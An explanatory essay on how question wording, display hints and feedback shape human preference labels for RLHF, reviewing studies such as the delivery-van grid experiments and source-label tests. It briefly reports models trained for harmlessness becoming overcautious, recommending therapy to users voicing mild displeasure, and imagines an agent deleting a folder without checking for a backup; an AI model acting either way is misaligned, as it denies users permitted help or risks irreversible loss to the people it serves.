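# How question wording, order and feedback affect the reliability of human preference labels for AI training

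## What a preference label records and what makes it reliable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it for qualities that a program cannot easily check, such as the clarity of an explanation or the pacing of a story. The people who make these judgements, mostly for pay, are called raters. A preference label records that a rater chose one output over another for the same prompt.

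In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert treats it as basic that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. The format relies on this observation. The judgement is relative, though, so if both responses are wrong, the label records only which one the rater found less bad.

### One comparison from start to finish

NVIDIA published an unusually well-documented set of preference labels in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The prompts came from logs of real chatbot conversations, and two different language models each wrote a response. Two outside vendors recruited more than 6,400 raters, who judged about 40,000 of these pairs. Raters read the conversation so far and both responses, and could use a search engine but no AI tools. The guidelines asked them to score each response separately on five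 qualities before comparing the two. They made the comparison on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no midpoint, though they could also declare neither response valid. They then justified their choice in a sentence or two. Three to five raters judged each pair independently.

Guidelines define what counts as good before the rater reads either response, so their wording can affect the label. Wang and colleagues told raters of computer code to consider whether it had enough comments, and told raters working in other languages to penalise replies in the wrong language. The wording of the question matters too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, participants picked the answer they would prefer to receive, and could say "about the same". Someone who finds one response more thorough but would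 rather not read it might answer that question differently from "which is better?". A change in the label caused by wording, when the outputs stay the same, is a framing effect.

Order can affect a label because one response has to appear first or on the left. A change in the label caused by this placement is a position effect. The rater has usually judged other pairs earlier in the session, and any influence of those pairs on the current choice is a sequence effect. The five separate scores in the NVIDIA task may have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because a rater who has just given one response higher marks is already partly committed to preferring it.

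Post-judgement feedback can affect a rater's confidence in the judgement just made or influence later judgements. A reviewer may send work back, or a message may tell the rater that most others agreed. Many projects also mix gold questions, which have known answers, into the real work and tell raters when they miss one. Wang and colleagues noticed that raters at one vendor mostly chose the stronger verdicts, while raters at the other clustered near the middle. The first vendor's feedback may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to judge more boldly. Alternatively, the second vendor's prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less.

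People who use the labels see little of this history. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the available datasets typically include the prompt, the two responses and the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes a rater ID. They usually omit what the rater had seen before and how long the rater had been working. Buyers and vendors also normally keep the instructions private, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*.

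### From labels to a trained model

Training usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example responses. They then use preference labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the fine-tuned model's responses.

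The link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write d for the score of response A minus the score of response B. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

With a gap of 0.5, e^(−0.5) is about 0.607, and 1 divided by 1.607 is about 62%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the result, because it depends only on the gap.

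Training infers the scores from the labels. The reward model starts with rough scores, and each label adjusts them to make the rater's choice more probable. The adjustment is larger when the current scores made that choice less probable. If A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, the model gives A a 62% chance of being chosen. A label for A then widens the gap in proportion to the remaining 38%, while a label for B narrows it in proportion to 62%. A wrong label that contradicts the current scores therefore changes them more than a correct label that confirms them.

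Most developers reduce the strength scale to "chosen" and "rejected" before this step, so a hesitant label usually counts as much as an emphatic one. The formula is also used beyond its original purpose. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) distinguishes estimating scores for a set of competitors from predicting scores for new items. A reward model has to predict, because it scores texts that no rater has compared, and what it learns from one pair affects its scores for similar texts.

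Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which applies the same formula to the language model's own probabilities, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Others replace the simple score with a "generative" reward model, which writes out an assessment before judging. NVIDIA trained one for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on human preference labels and synthetic safety data. Raters' errors can affect training under all of these designs.

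### What humans still label in 2026

AI training now uses automatic checks and AI judges alongside human labels. A program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, and the result can serve directly as the reward. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer practice in which an AI judge scores a response against a list of explicit criteria. AI models also produce preference labels themselves.

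Human feedback now plays a small part in some training pipelines. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA made automatic checks the primary stage of reinforcement learning and kept RLHF for a separate, later stage aimed at instruction-following and general interaction quality. The lighter model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) went through only fine-tuning and automatic checks. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes an RLHF stage but needs no new human labels because it uses a public reward model. That reward model was trained on earlier preference labels, so the reliability of those labels still matters.

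The largest developers still pay for human preference labels. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks it gives to crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human preference data among the data used in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Neither company gives the proportion of human to AI labels, and Lambert writes that it is unknown for the latest models.

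Human labels may still be worth paying for because they help predict preferences that AI judges often miss. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge working without examples predicted participants' clear preferences 59.6% of the time, and ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%. A predictor trained on other participants' labels reached 72.8%. The task depended on how much personal detail people wanted in their answers, which an outside judge has to guess.

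### Accuracy, stability, agreement and calibration

"Reliable" can mean at least four things. Accuracy is how often a label matches an independent standard, such as a checkable fact or an expert verdict. Stability is how often the same rater gives the same label when shown the same comparison again. Agreement is how often different raters give the same label. Calibration is how closely a rater's confidence, stated as a probability or a rating, matches how often the rater is right. For example, a well-calibrated rater is correct on about 90% of the judgements they make with 90% confidence.

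Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics will shorten a cold. Response A is warm and neatly laid out, and it recommends taking antibiotics. Response B explains in one flat sentence that antibiotics do not act on viruses. Five raters all choose A, each with 90% confidence, and all choose A again a week later. Agreement and stability are perfect, but accuracy is zero. If the raters do the same on every medical question of this sort, they are also badly calibrated on those questions.

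A strength rating does not measure confidence, because a rater can be quite certain that one response is slightly better. This difference matters for proposals to use confidence in training. In its *Cognitive Science* agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists as an open problem whether developers should give less weight to hesitant choices or to poorly calibrated raters. Either approach needs confidence ratings that track accuracy.

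Published agreement figures need careful reading because they depend on which data the publishers discarded. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance; the weighted version penalises large disagreements more. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 after keeping the three closest verdicts on each pair of responses, then dropping the pairs on which even those three differed widely. Without that kind of selection, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found 0.268 in the MultiPref dataset and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA collection. Preference labels from the HelpSteer2 project reach 0.878 after NVIDIA's filtering. The tasks differed somewhat, since the 0.389 comes from raters who scored each response separately, but selection probably explains much of the difference.

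Researchers measure stability less often because they have to pay for the same work twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test on real preference labels. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their earlier pairs again, with their first choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first said "much better" and 59% when they had said "slightly better". Some of the changed answers may be moves to "about the same" rather than reversals, and ten people is a very small sample.

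Suppose a rater has a settled preference on every pair and reports it 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. That rater will match their first label in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of repeats. A self-match rate of 68% is therefore about what we would expect if a fifth of all labels were mistakes.

Other rating tasks can look much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how alike two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. But similarity doesn't depend on which response comes first, and rating it doesn't involve a preference, so this result is weak evidence about how consistently people choose the better response.

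### Random and systematic error

Random error comes from mistakes that favor neither response consistently. Suppose 62% of all suitable raters would prefer A. A sample of 100 labels will typically miss that share by about 5 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about half a point. Collecting more labels does not remove every effect of carelessness. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the share settles at about 61%, however large the sample. The reward model then learns a slightly smaller gap between the responses but still scores A higher.

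Systematic error pushes labels in one direction. Suppose a phrase in the instructions makes B look better, and the share preferring A drops to 48%. With 100 labels, that is a near tie that nobody would trust, but with 10,000 it looks like solid evidence for B. Adding labels only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The agreement statistic doesn't reveal the error, because every labeler read the same phrase.

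Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this general argument about one possible source of such error, the strain of the work itself. Averaging reduces shifts in judgement that are independent and centred on a stable preference, but it doesn't remove a persistent shift in one direction, even if no rater influences another. They offer a hypothesis and a way to test it, with no data from raters, but the mathematics also applies to wording, order and feedback. They treat correlation as a separate problem, because raters whose errors are correlated supply less information than their number suggests. By the standard formula from survey sampling, 100 raters whose errors correlate at 0.1 provide about as much information as nine independent raters.

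### When a comparison has no correct answer

In his lecture, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question that no fact settles. AISI's agenda assumes that outputs have a true quality that is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it yet. That assumption is reasonable for code, which will run or fail, and for advice with consequences. For the goldfish poems, the possible standards are the verdict of experienced readers, the verdict of the people who will use the model, or the rater's own settled preference.

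The last of these requires that a settled preference exists. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that often it does not. They draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in his 1995 work on "the construction of preference" that people often have no ready ranking and build one while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. One sign of this is preference reversal, in which people choose A over B when asked to pick but give B the higher number when asked to rate them.

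This evidence comes from psychology experiments and opinion surveys, and it applies only partly to preference labelling. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete texts is sometimes a more direct task than answering an abstract survey question, and that many raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect raters to form preferences as they answer when the judgement involves values or ambiguity, as with political neutrality or emotional support. In two rating datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, they found that raters contradicted themselves on near-identical material.

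They propose consistency as the practical test. A genuine preference should hold over time and across equivalent wordings, fit with the person's related attitudes, and predict what the person actually chooses. A label can pass this test and still not mean what the developer thinks it means. For example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant "supportive", will pass every repeat test.

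Variation alone does not make a label worthless. If a rater prefers A in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that as a weak preference for A, and the Bradley-Terry model can represent it as a score gap of about 1.1. They object to variation that follows surface wording or presentation order, which a model trained on the labels should not learn.

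## How the wording of the question changes the choice

A question's wording can alter a preference label by changing which quality the rater judges, presupposing part of the answer, or asking for the worse response instead of the better one. Some evidence on how wording changes the quality being judged comes from research on AI-written text. The classic experiments on leading and reversed questions come from eyewitness psychology, opinion polling and decision research, so they apply less directly to a rater comparing two chatbot replies.

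### Judging a different quality

A rater who is asked "Which response is better?" has to decide what "better" means. Many projects instead ask about a specific quality, and how they define it can reverse the rater's choice. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle images as well as text, told raters to score helpfulness from 0 to 3 while ignoring safety and ethics. A reply without detailed content scores 0, even if it raises a valid safety concern. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account. A working guide would score higher than a short refusal, though the same rater might well think the refusal is the better reply. These instructions make sense if the developer measures safety separately, but anyone who later treats the helpfulness labels as general approval will misread them.

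Helpfulness and safety can conflict on a large share of pairs. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the dataset's recorded choice on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed on only 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. All three scorers were models, so the result shows how far helpfulness and safety diverge, but not how people respond to a question about either.

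People's choices also depend on which quality they are asked to judge. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts written by people with versions that a language model had tried to improve. They favoured the model's versions moderately for clarity and excitement, but only slightly for authenticity. A developer who asked only about authenticity would have concluded that the editing made little difference. Five participants said in interviews that most of the questions, though not the one about clarity, were hard to answer because they were subjective.

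*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) showed 100 university students pairs of answers, each with one answer from a real user of a discussion platform and one from an AI model. For each pair, the students chose which answer looked more like a real user's work and which they would prefer to "like or endorse". Endorsement is narrower than quality, since a reader can find an answer useful without wanting to be seen supporting it.

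Neither study isolates the effect of wording, because the questions clearly differ in meaning and the same people answered all of them. A stricter test gives different wordings to randomly assigned groups and keeps everything else the same.

### Questions that presuppose an answer

Loftus and Palmer ran the best-known test of this kind in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974). They showed 45 students films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, changing only the verb that described the collision. The average estimate was just over 40 miles per hour for "smashed", 34 for "hit" and about 32 for "contacted".

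Loftus and Palmer tested whether the verb changed what students remembered or only their speed estimates. They showed a film to another 150 students and asked them a week later whether they had noticed broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students who had read "smashed" remembered glass, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed.

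A rater usually has both responses on the screen, so a leading question is less likely to create false memories than to influence guesses. For example, "How much more helpful is Response A?" presupposes that A is more helpful, and "Which response corrects the user's mistake more tactfully?" presupposes that the user made one. A careful rater can reread the conversation and reject the premise, but a rater with forty more pairs to judge may not, and any resulting error is systematic.

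### Asking for the worse response

Survey research suggests that raters may choose differently when asked which of two options is worse rather than which is better, even though the two questions are logically equivalent. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites the finding that people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television and whether it should "allow" them. In an early poll reported in Donald Rugg's *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941), 54% of Americans said they would forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75% of a comparable group would not allow them. Forbidding and not allowing have the same practical effect, but "forbid" sounds harsher.

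Shafir found a related asymmetry in *Choosing Versus Rejecting* (1993). In one problem, participants read about two parents in a custody dispute. Parent A was average in every respect. Parent B had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When the question was which parent should get custody, 64% named B. When it was which parent should be denied custody, 55% named B. These figures would add up to 100% if the two questions were mirror images, but they add up to 119%. Shafir proposed that people look for merits when choosing and for faults when rejecting, so they can pick an option with plenty of both in answer to either question.

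For preference labels, this would mean that a brilliant response with one glaring error could be chosen both when labelers are asked which response is better and when they are asked which is worse. The effect is well known, but it has not replicated consistently. In *Accentuation and Compatibility* (2021), Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems gave a similar result, two gave the opposite and four showed no effect. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the two questions are interchangeable, but also can't predict which responses labelers will judge inconsistently.

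In practice, AI developers have asked raters to choose the worse item. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had raters try to provoke harmful replies and choose the more harmful of two. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. Some of the resulting models were overly cautious about mildly sensitive remarks, for example recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The paper attributes this to too much training for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. It adds that, beyond the first turn of a conversation, the models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like.

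The reversed question probably contributed to that gap. Each choice recorded a reply to avoid and steered the conversation towards more harm, so later replies had little chance to show a difficult request handled well. Anthropic partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The gap is evidence of how a question affects which conversations are collected, but it doesn't show whether raters would have ranked the same pairs differently if asked for the less harmful reply.

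### Different questions about the same paths

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran a stricter test in which they assigned raters to groups at random and varied only the question. The raters compared short paths taken by a delivery van on a grid, rather than written responses. The van loses one point for each ordinary move, or two on brick. A coin adds a point and a roadblock subtracts one. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either event ends the trip. Raters learned these rules by driving the van on practice maps, then judged 50 pairs of paths, most of them three moves long.

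Suppose path A leads away from the destination but picks up three coins, for a score of 0. Path B leads straight towards the destination without picking up any coins, for a score of −3. A has the higher score so far, but the best total the van can still reach is 45 after A and 46 after B, so B is the better path.

The researchers call the score so far "partial return". "Regret" is the number of points lost through imperfect play, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. In the Bradley-Terry formula, d can be the gap in either quantity. With partial return, the gap is 3 in A's favour, and the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 95% of the time. With regret, the gap is 1 in B's favour, and it predicts that they will choose B about 73% of the time. An algorithm that assumes one standard while raters use the other will therefore learn incorrectly from their choices.

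The control group answered the question "Which path do you prefer?" For the reworded versions, the researchers proposed candidate questions and chose among them by ranked-choice vote. In a follow-up, they added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random, so a sensible move could turn out badly. This separates regret from a third standard, "change in expected return", which also counts where the van happened to land.

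| Grid | Question | Intended standard | Shift compared with the control question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance involved, 9 raters per question | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Small but significant |
| No chance involved, 9 raters per question | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Not significant |
| Random tunnels, 10 raters per question | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Change in expected return | Not significant, but a significant shift towards regret |
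| Random tunnels, 10 raters per question | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Not significant |

In the grid without tunnels, a rule that always picks the higher score so far matched 54.8% of the control group's labels and 65.2% of the labels from raters asked about immediate outcomes. Those raters' choices still varied with how well placed the van was at the end, so they did not ignore the future.

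The decision-making question changed the labels very little. A rule that picks the path with less regret matched 69.9% of labels in the control group and 68.7% in the group that read the new question. Raters were apparently already judging the quality of the driving, so there was little room for the new wording to shift their choices further that way.

Even researchers who choose a question's wording carefully may not predict its effect. In the tunnel experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expected "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it moved labels significantly closer to the regret standard. Perhaps some raters took "to start with" to mean "as an opening move", which would make the question about decisions. The result may also be due to chance, since the researchers made several comparisons and had not predicted this one.

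#### Effects on the learned reward

The researchers also examined what an algorithm learned from each set of labels. They divided the labels into training sets of various sizes, had the algorithm infer the value of each feature of the grid, and worked out the best way to drive given those values. They scored this driving by the true rules, on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is perfect play, and counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal.

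In the grid without tunnels, both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the control question when the algorithm assumed the matching standard, even though the decision-making question had barely changed the labels. In the grid with tunnels, the "to start with" question also did better than the control, but the decision-making question did so only with larger training sets. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged these differences by comparing curves and did not test them for significance, so the results support the modest claim that changing one sentence can affect what the algorithm learns.

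#### What nine raters can show

The researchers planned for ten raters per question in the first experiment but used nine, because they could not find a tenth in the decision-making group who passed the comprehension test before the pool of available people might have changed. They excluded 33 of 60 participants, either for low scores on a quiz about the rules or for preferring a path that ended in a sheep over one that didn't. The quiz came after the labelling, so the question wording could have influenced who remained, though exclusion rates were similar across groups, at between 50% and 59%.

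The significance tests treat each label as independent, although every rater supplied about 48 of them. Someone who habitually counts coins will do so on pair after pair. If, for example, labels from the same rater correlated at just 0.05, the standard survey formula would reduce the 434 labels in the control group to the equivalent of about 130 independent ones. The 10-point shift for "immediate outcomes" would then be about 1.7 standard errors instead of about three, below the usual threshold for significance. This rough calculation ignores that all groups judged the same pairs, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Still, the finding could depend on the habits of a few people.

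The results are also hard to transfer to chatbot labels because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, most language model training compares single responses, where the differences between their standards largely disappear. A closer parallel is a rater comparing two runs by an AI agent. In one run, the agent deletes a folder without checking for a backup but causes no harm, while in the other it checks first and takes longer. "Which had the better outcome?" and "Which made better decisions?" could easily produce opposite labels.

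### Rewording the prompt instead of the question

In a survey by Ghafouri and colleagues that comes closer to ordinary chatbot material, 15 people rated from 1 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer certain prompts. The survey included two pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses without exploiting them, and the second came from someone "studying penetration testing" who wanted the detailed steps. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between the two prompts in a pair, and the shift was statistically significant for one of the pairs.

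This result shows that people react to surface features of the material they judge. It is not a framing effect in the sense used here, because the question to the raters stayed the same throughout. The survey did vary one question, asking either how much people "like" an answer or how much they "prefer" it, but the paper reports no result for that comparison.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The mean of 17.7 and standard deviation of 11.5 imply that one pair shifted by about 26 points or more and the other by roughly 6 to 10. Yet only two of the 15 participants (about 13%) reportedly changed any rating by 15 points or more. Both can be true only if those two people moved across almost the entire scale and the other thirteen moved nearly 15 points in the same direction.

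A larger comparison in the same paper shows how unreliable a survey of 15 people can be. In the PluriHarms dataset, 90 people had rated both versions of the security prompt. The averages were 48.2 and 49.3, a difference of about 1 point, compared with at least 6 points among the 15 people.

In the larger group, 22.2% of raters gave the two security prompts ratings more than 30 points apart, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. On two prompts about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, a similar share of raters, 24.2%, changed by more than 30 points, but the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Adding more raters would average out the inconsistency on the security prompts, but not the shift on the reactor prompts.

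That shift is an error only if the two reactor prompts really are equivalent. One is about how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", and the other is about how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater could reasonably find the first more worrying. A single researcher decided which pairs counted as equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

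### Whether any wording is neutral

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose "Which path do you prefer?" as their control because they wanted a question with little influence. It presupposes nothing and doesn't name a quality to judge. Raters still supplied a quality themselves, and mostly the same one, since their labels fitted the regret standard much better than partial return (the score so far). Even with this plain question, a developer whose algorithm assumed that people compare partial returns would have misread the labels.

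The researchers conclude that developers should word the question to suit the algorithm. When people's choices don't follow the formula the algorithm assumes, developers can look for a formula that describes those choices better, or adjust the question until the choices fit. Adjusting the question may be worthwhile even when a more realistic formula exists, because a simpler one may need fewer labels or less computation. On the researchers' account, the adjustment changes only how raters express their values.

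D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, are more suspicious of this influence. They describe RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour and then filter out or merge their disagreements, so the labels, and in turn the product, reflect the developer's own standards. They argue that current practice falls short of survey research norms on basic points, including whether the questions measure what they are supposed to measure. They also reviewed OpenAI's public technical reports and product documents from 2017 onwards, and conclude that too little is disclosed about RLHF for outsiders to evaluate the systems properly.

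These positions are closer than they may appear. Booth is an author of both papers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* to support the view that preference labels are survey measurements. Both papers accept that how developers collect labels shapes the result. A developer could also steer raters deliberately and publish exactly how. The remaining dispute is whether a good fit between labels and algorithm is enough to justify the steering.

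The effect of a question's wording depends on whether raters have settled values before they read it. In the grid experiments, the researchers had taught raters that a coin was worth one point and the destination 50, so the wording could change which calculation they made but not the value of a coin. If raters instead form a preference while answering, as Ghafouri and colleagues expect on value-laden material, the wording helps to create the preference being recorded. Labels could then fit the algorithm well but reflect nothing that raters would endorse under another wording. Measuring fit can't reveal this problem, which strengthens the case for disclosure.

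Kern and colleagues describe the same choice in their experiment, which randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts of a task on offensive tweets. When all the options appeared on one screen, people marked 51.6% of the tweets as offensive. When the question about offensive language had its own screen, just before or after one about hate speech, they marked about 59%. Either each tweet has one true label and at least one of these layouts introduces error, or both sets of labels are equally valid and the task's designer decides which definition of "offensive" the model is trained on.

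The effect of wording on preference labels probably varies with the material. With code, a developer can test several wordings and keep the one that most often leads raters to choose the working program. With poems, the wording helps define what counts as better, and "Which is more original?" is no more correct a question than "Which would you rather read again?". Kern and colleagues report that survey research also finds questions about opinions more sensitive to wording than questions about facts. The largest effects are therefore likely where accuracy is least useful for choosing between wordings.

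Some wordings are still worse than others. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, recommend avoiding leading or ambiguous terms, putting definitions on the screen and testing instructions on a few people first. They also warn against double-barrelled questions. For example, a rater who finds response A more helpful and response B more honest has no correct way to answer "Which response is more helpful and honest?" These rules remove hidden premises and confusion, but the developer must still decide whether to ask about helpfulness or honesty. Eckman and colleagues therefore also want developers to publish their labelling instructions and screenshots of what raters saw.

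## How hints shown beside the question change the choice

Even when the question is neutral, the screen may show a hint, which is information that favours one response before the rater has judged either. Hints include claims about what most people chose, labels suggested by a model, scores, and the names of the systems that wrote the responses. Developers add some hints to help raters, while others result from careless design. Researchers have tested the effect of telling raters what most people chose in ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers. Most other evidence comes from related tasks, such as sorting tweets, checking facts or comparing human and AI writing, so it applies less directly to preference labels.

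### Anchoring and reasonable trust

A hint can change a rater's choice through anchoring or through trust. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, even if it carries no information. A rater who trusts a hint treats it as evidence, which is often sensible. Suppose a rater working alone is right on 70% of pairs, a model's suggestions are right on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. The model is right and the rater wrong on 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of pairs, and the rater is right and the model wrong on 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. When they disagree, following the model is therefore correct about 63% of the time. If the suggestions were right only half the time, following them in a disagreement would be correct 30% of the time.

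When a hint is right, anchoring and trust both move the label towards it. Researchers try to separate the two effects by making some hints wrong or assigning hints at random. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this with AI judges, showing them earlier scores unrelated to the quality of the answer, so any shift towards those scores could not reflect useful information.

A human rater who follows a wrong hint may be trusting it in good faith, with no reason to doubt it. Researchers can learn more by comparing raters who saw hints with raters who saw none, separately for right and wrong hints. If raters can tell the two apart, right hints should help more than wrong hints hurt. Researchers can also check whether raters become warier after several wrong hints, as reasonable raters should.

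### A claimed majority

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested AI judges and then ran a similar test on 75 crowd workers. Each worker compared pairs of AI answers to a single question, such as whether Queen Elizabeth I read the works of Jean-Paul Sartre. The screen also showed a reference answer and, below the two AI answers, a made-up note such as "85% of people believe that System A is better". Each worker saw 15 pairs twice, once with A named as the popular choice and once with B.

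On 47% of pairs, the workers chose the endorsed answer both times, even though the note endorsed a different answer each time. Someone choosing at random would do this on 25% of pairs, and someone with a firm preference would never do it.

The majority claim probably doesn't explain all of that 47%. In a parallel test with an irrelevant note, such as "System B likes to eat apples and oranges", choices still favoured the system it named on 35% of pairs. Unsteady judgement or the mere mention of a system's name could explain that 35%. The gap of 12 percentage points is a more cautious estimate of the majority claim's effect.

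More believable figures might have a larger effect. These workers were told that 85% of people endorsed one answer and later that 85% endorsed the other, so some may have realised that the figures were false. The experiment also can't show whether the figures anchored the workers' choices or the workers trusted them as evidence, because a large majority is normally decent evidence and nobody had told the workers to ignore it.

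### A score on the screen

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the effect of displayed numbers in their delivery-van grid. Beside each path, 39 raters saw its score so far and 43 saw the points it had lost through imperfect play, while a control group of 42 saw neither. All answered "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs of paths. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but each display moved labels significantly towards the measure it showed. An algorithm that assumed raters judged by that measure also learned near-optimal driving more often from these labels than from the control group's, at nearly every size of training set.

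The numbers were always true, so raters could reasonably rely on them and save some arithmetic. But different numbers could push raters towards opposite choices. If a detour for coins has the higher score so far but the direct path has lost fewer points, showing the scores pushes raters towards the detour, while showing the lost points pushes them towards the direct path. A true number can therefore distort a label by making one quality much easier to judge than the others.

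Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept because the display relied on the grid's true rules, and developers have no such rules for real tasks. A chatbot interface might instead show a word count or a reward model's score. If developers then used the labels to train that same reward model, it would partly learn from its own scores.

### The author's name

To test the effect of source labels, two experiments asked people to choose between a human text and an AI text, shown with no labels, true labels or swapped labels. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 of these judgements, using questions such as which paragraph was more readable. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech. One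 passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other from GPT-4.

| Task | Human text chosen, no labels | Human text chosen, true labels | Human text chosen, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |
| Literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% |

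The texts stayed the same across each row, so the labels caused the shifts. People more often chose the text labeled as human-written, even when the label was false. Some may have used the label as evidence, since AI text can contain invented facts. That would be a sensible reason to doubt a summary, but it is barely relevant to which paragraph is easier to read.

Haverals and Martin named Queneau and his translator in their labels, so respect for a published author may explain some of the shift in their study. They got similar results with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but tested those only on AI judges.

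Source labels don't always affect ratings. In *Know Your Author* (2026), people rated short stories attributed to a human, to an AI or to nobody, and the average ratings (4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively) did not differ reliably. Labels may have more influence when readers have to choose between a human text and an AI text shown side by side.

In most preference labelling, AI models wrote both responses, so the model's name is the more relevant hint. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on outputs and found large shifts in preference, but its judges were those same models. Human raters may react less strongly, or to different names. Developers can hide the names by calling the outputs "Response 1" and "Response 2".

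### Suggested labels

Some projects ask people to review a label that a model has already proposed. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had 21 students sort tweets by their attitude to government measures against the pandemic. The students labelled each tweet as unrelated, neutral comment, support or opposition. Seven students worked without suggestions. Another seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. For the last seven, the model also learned from each student's own labels during the second half of the work.

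On 60 of the expert-labelled tweets, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% for those who saw the expert-trained model's suggestions and 83% for those whose model also learned from the students. Agreement was also higher with suggestions, with kappas of 0.78 and 0.65 respectively, compared with 0.48 without them.

These gains depended on unusually accurate suggestions. The 60 tweets came from the model's own training data, so 97% of the suggestions were right in the expert-trained group and 94% in the other. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored above the average in either group. On tweets outside its training data, the model was right only 68% of the time.

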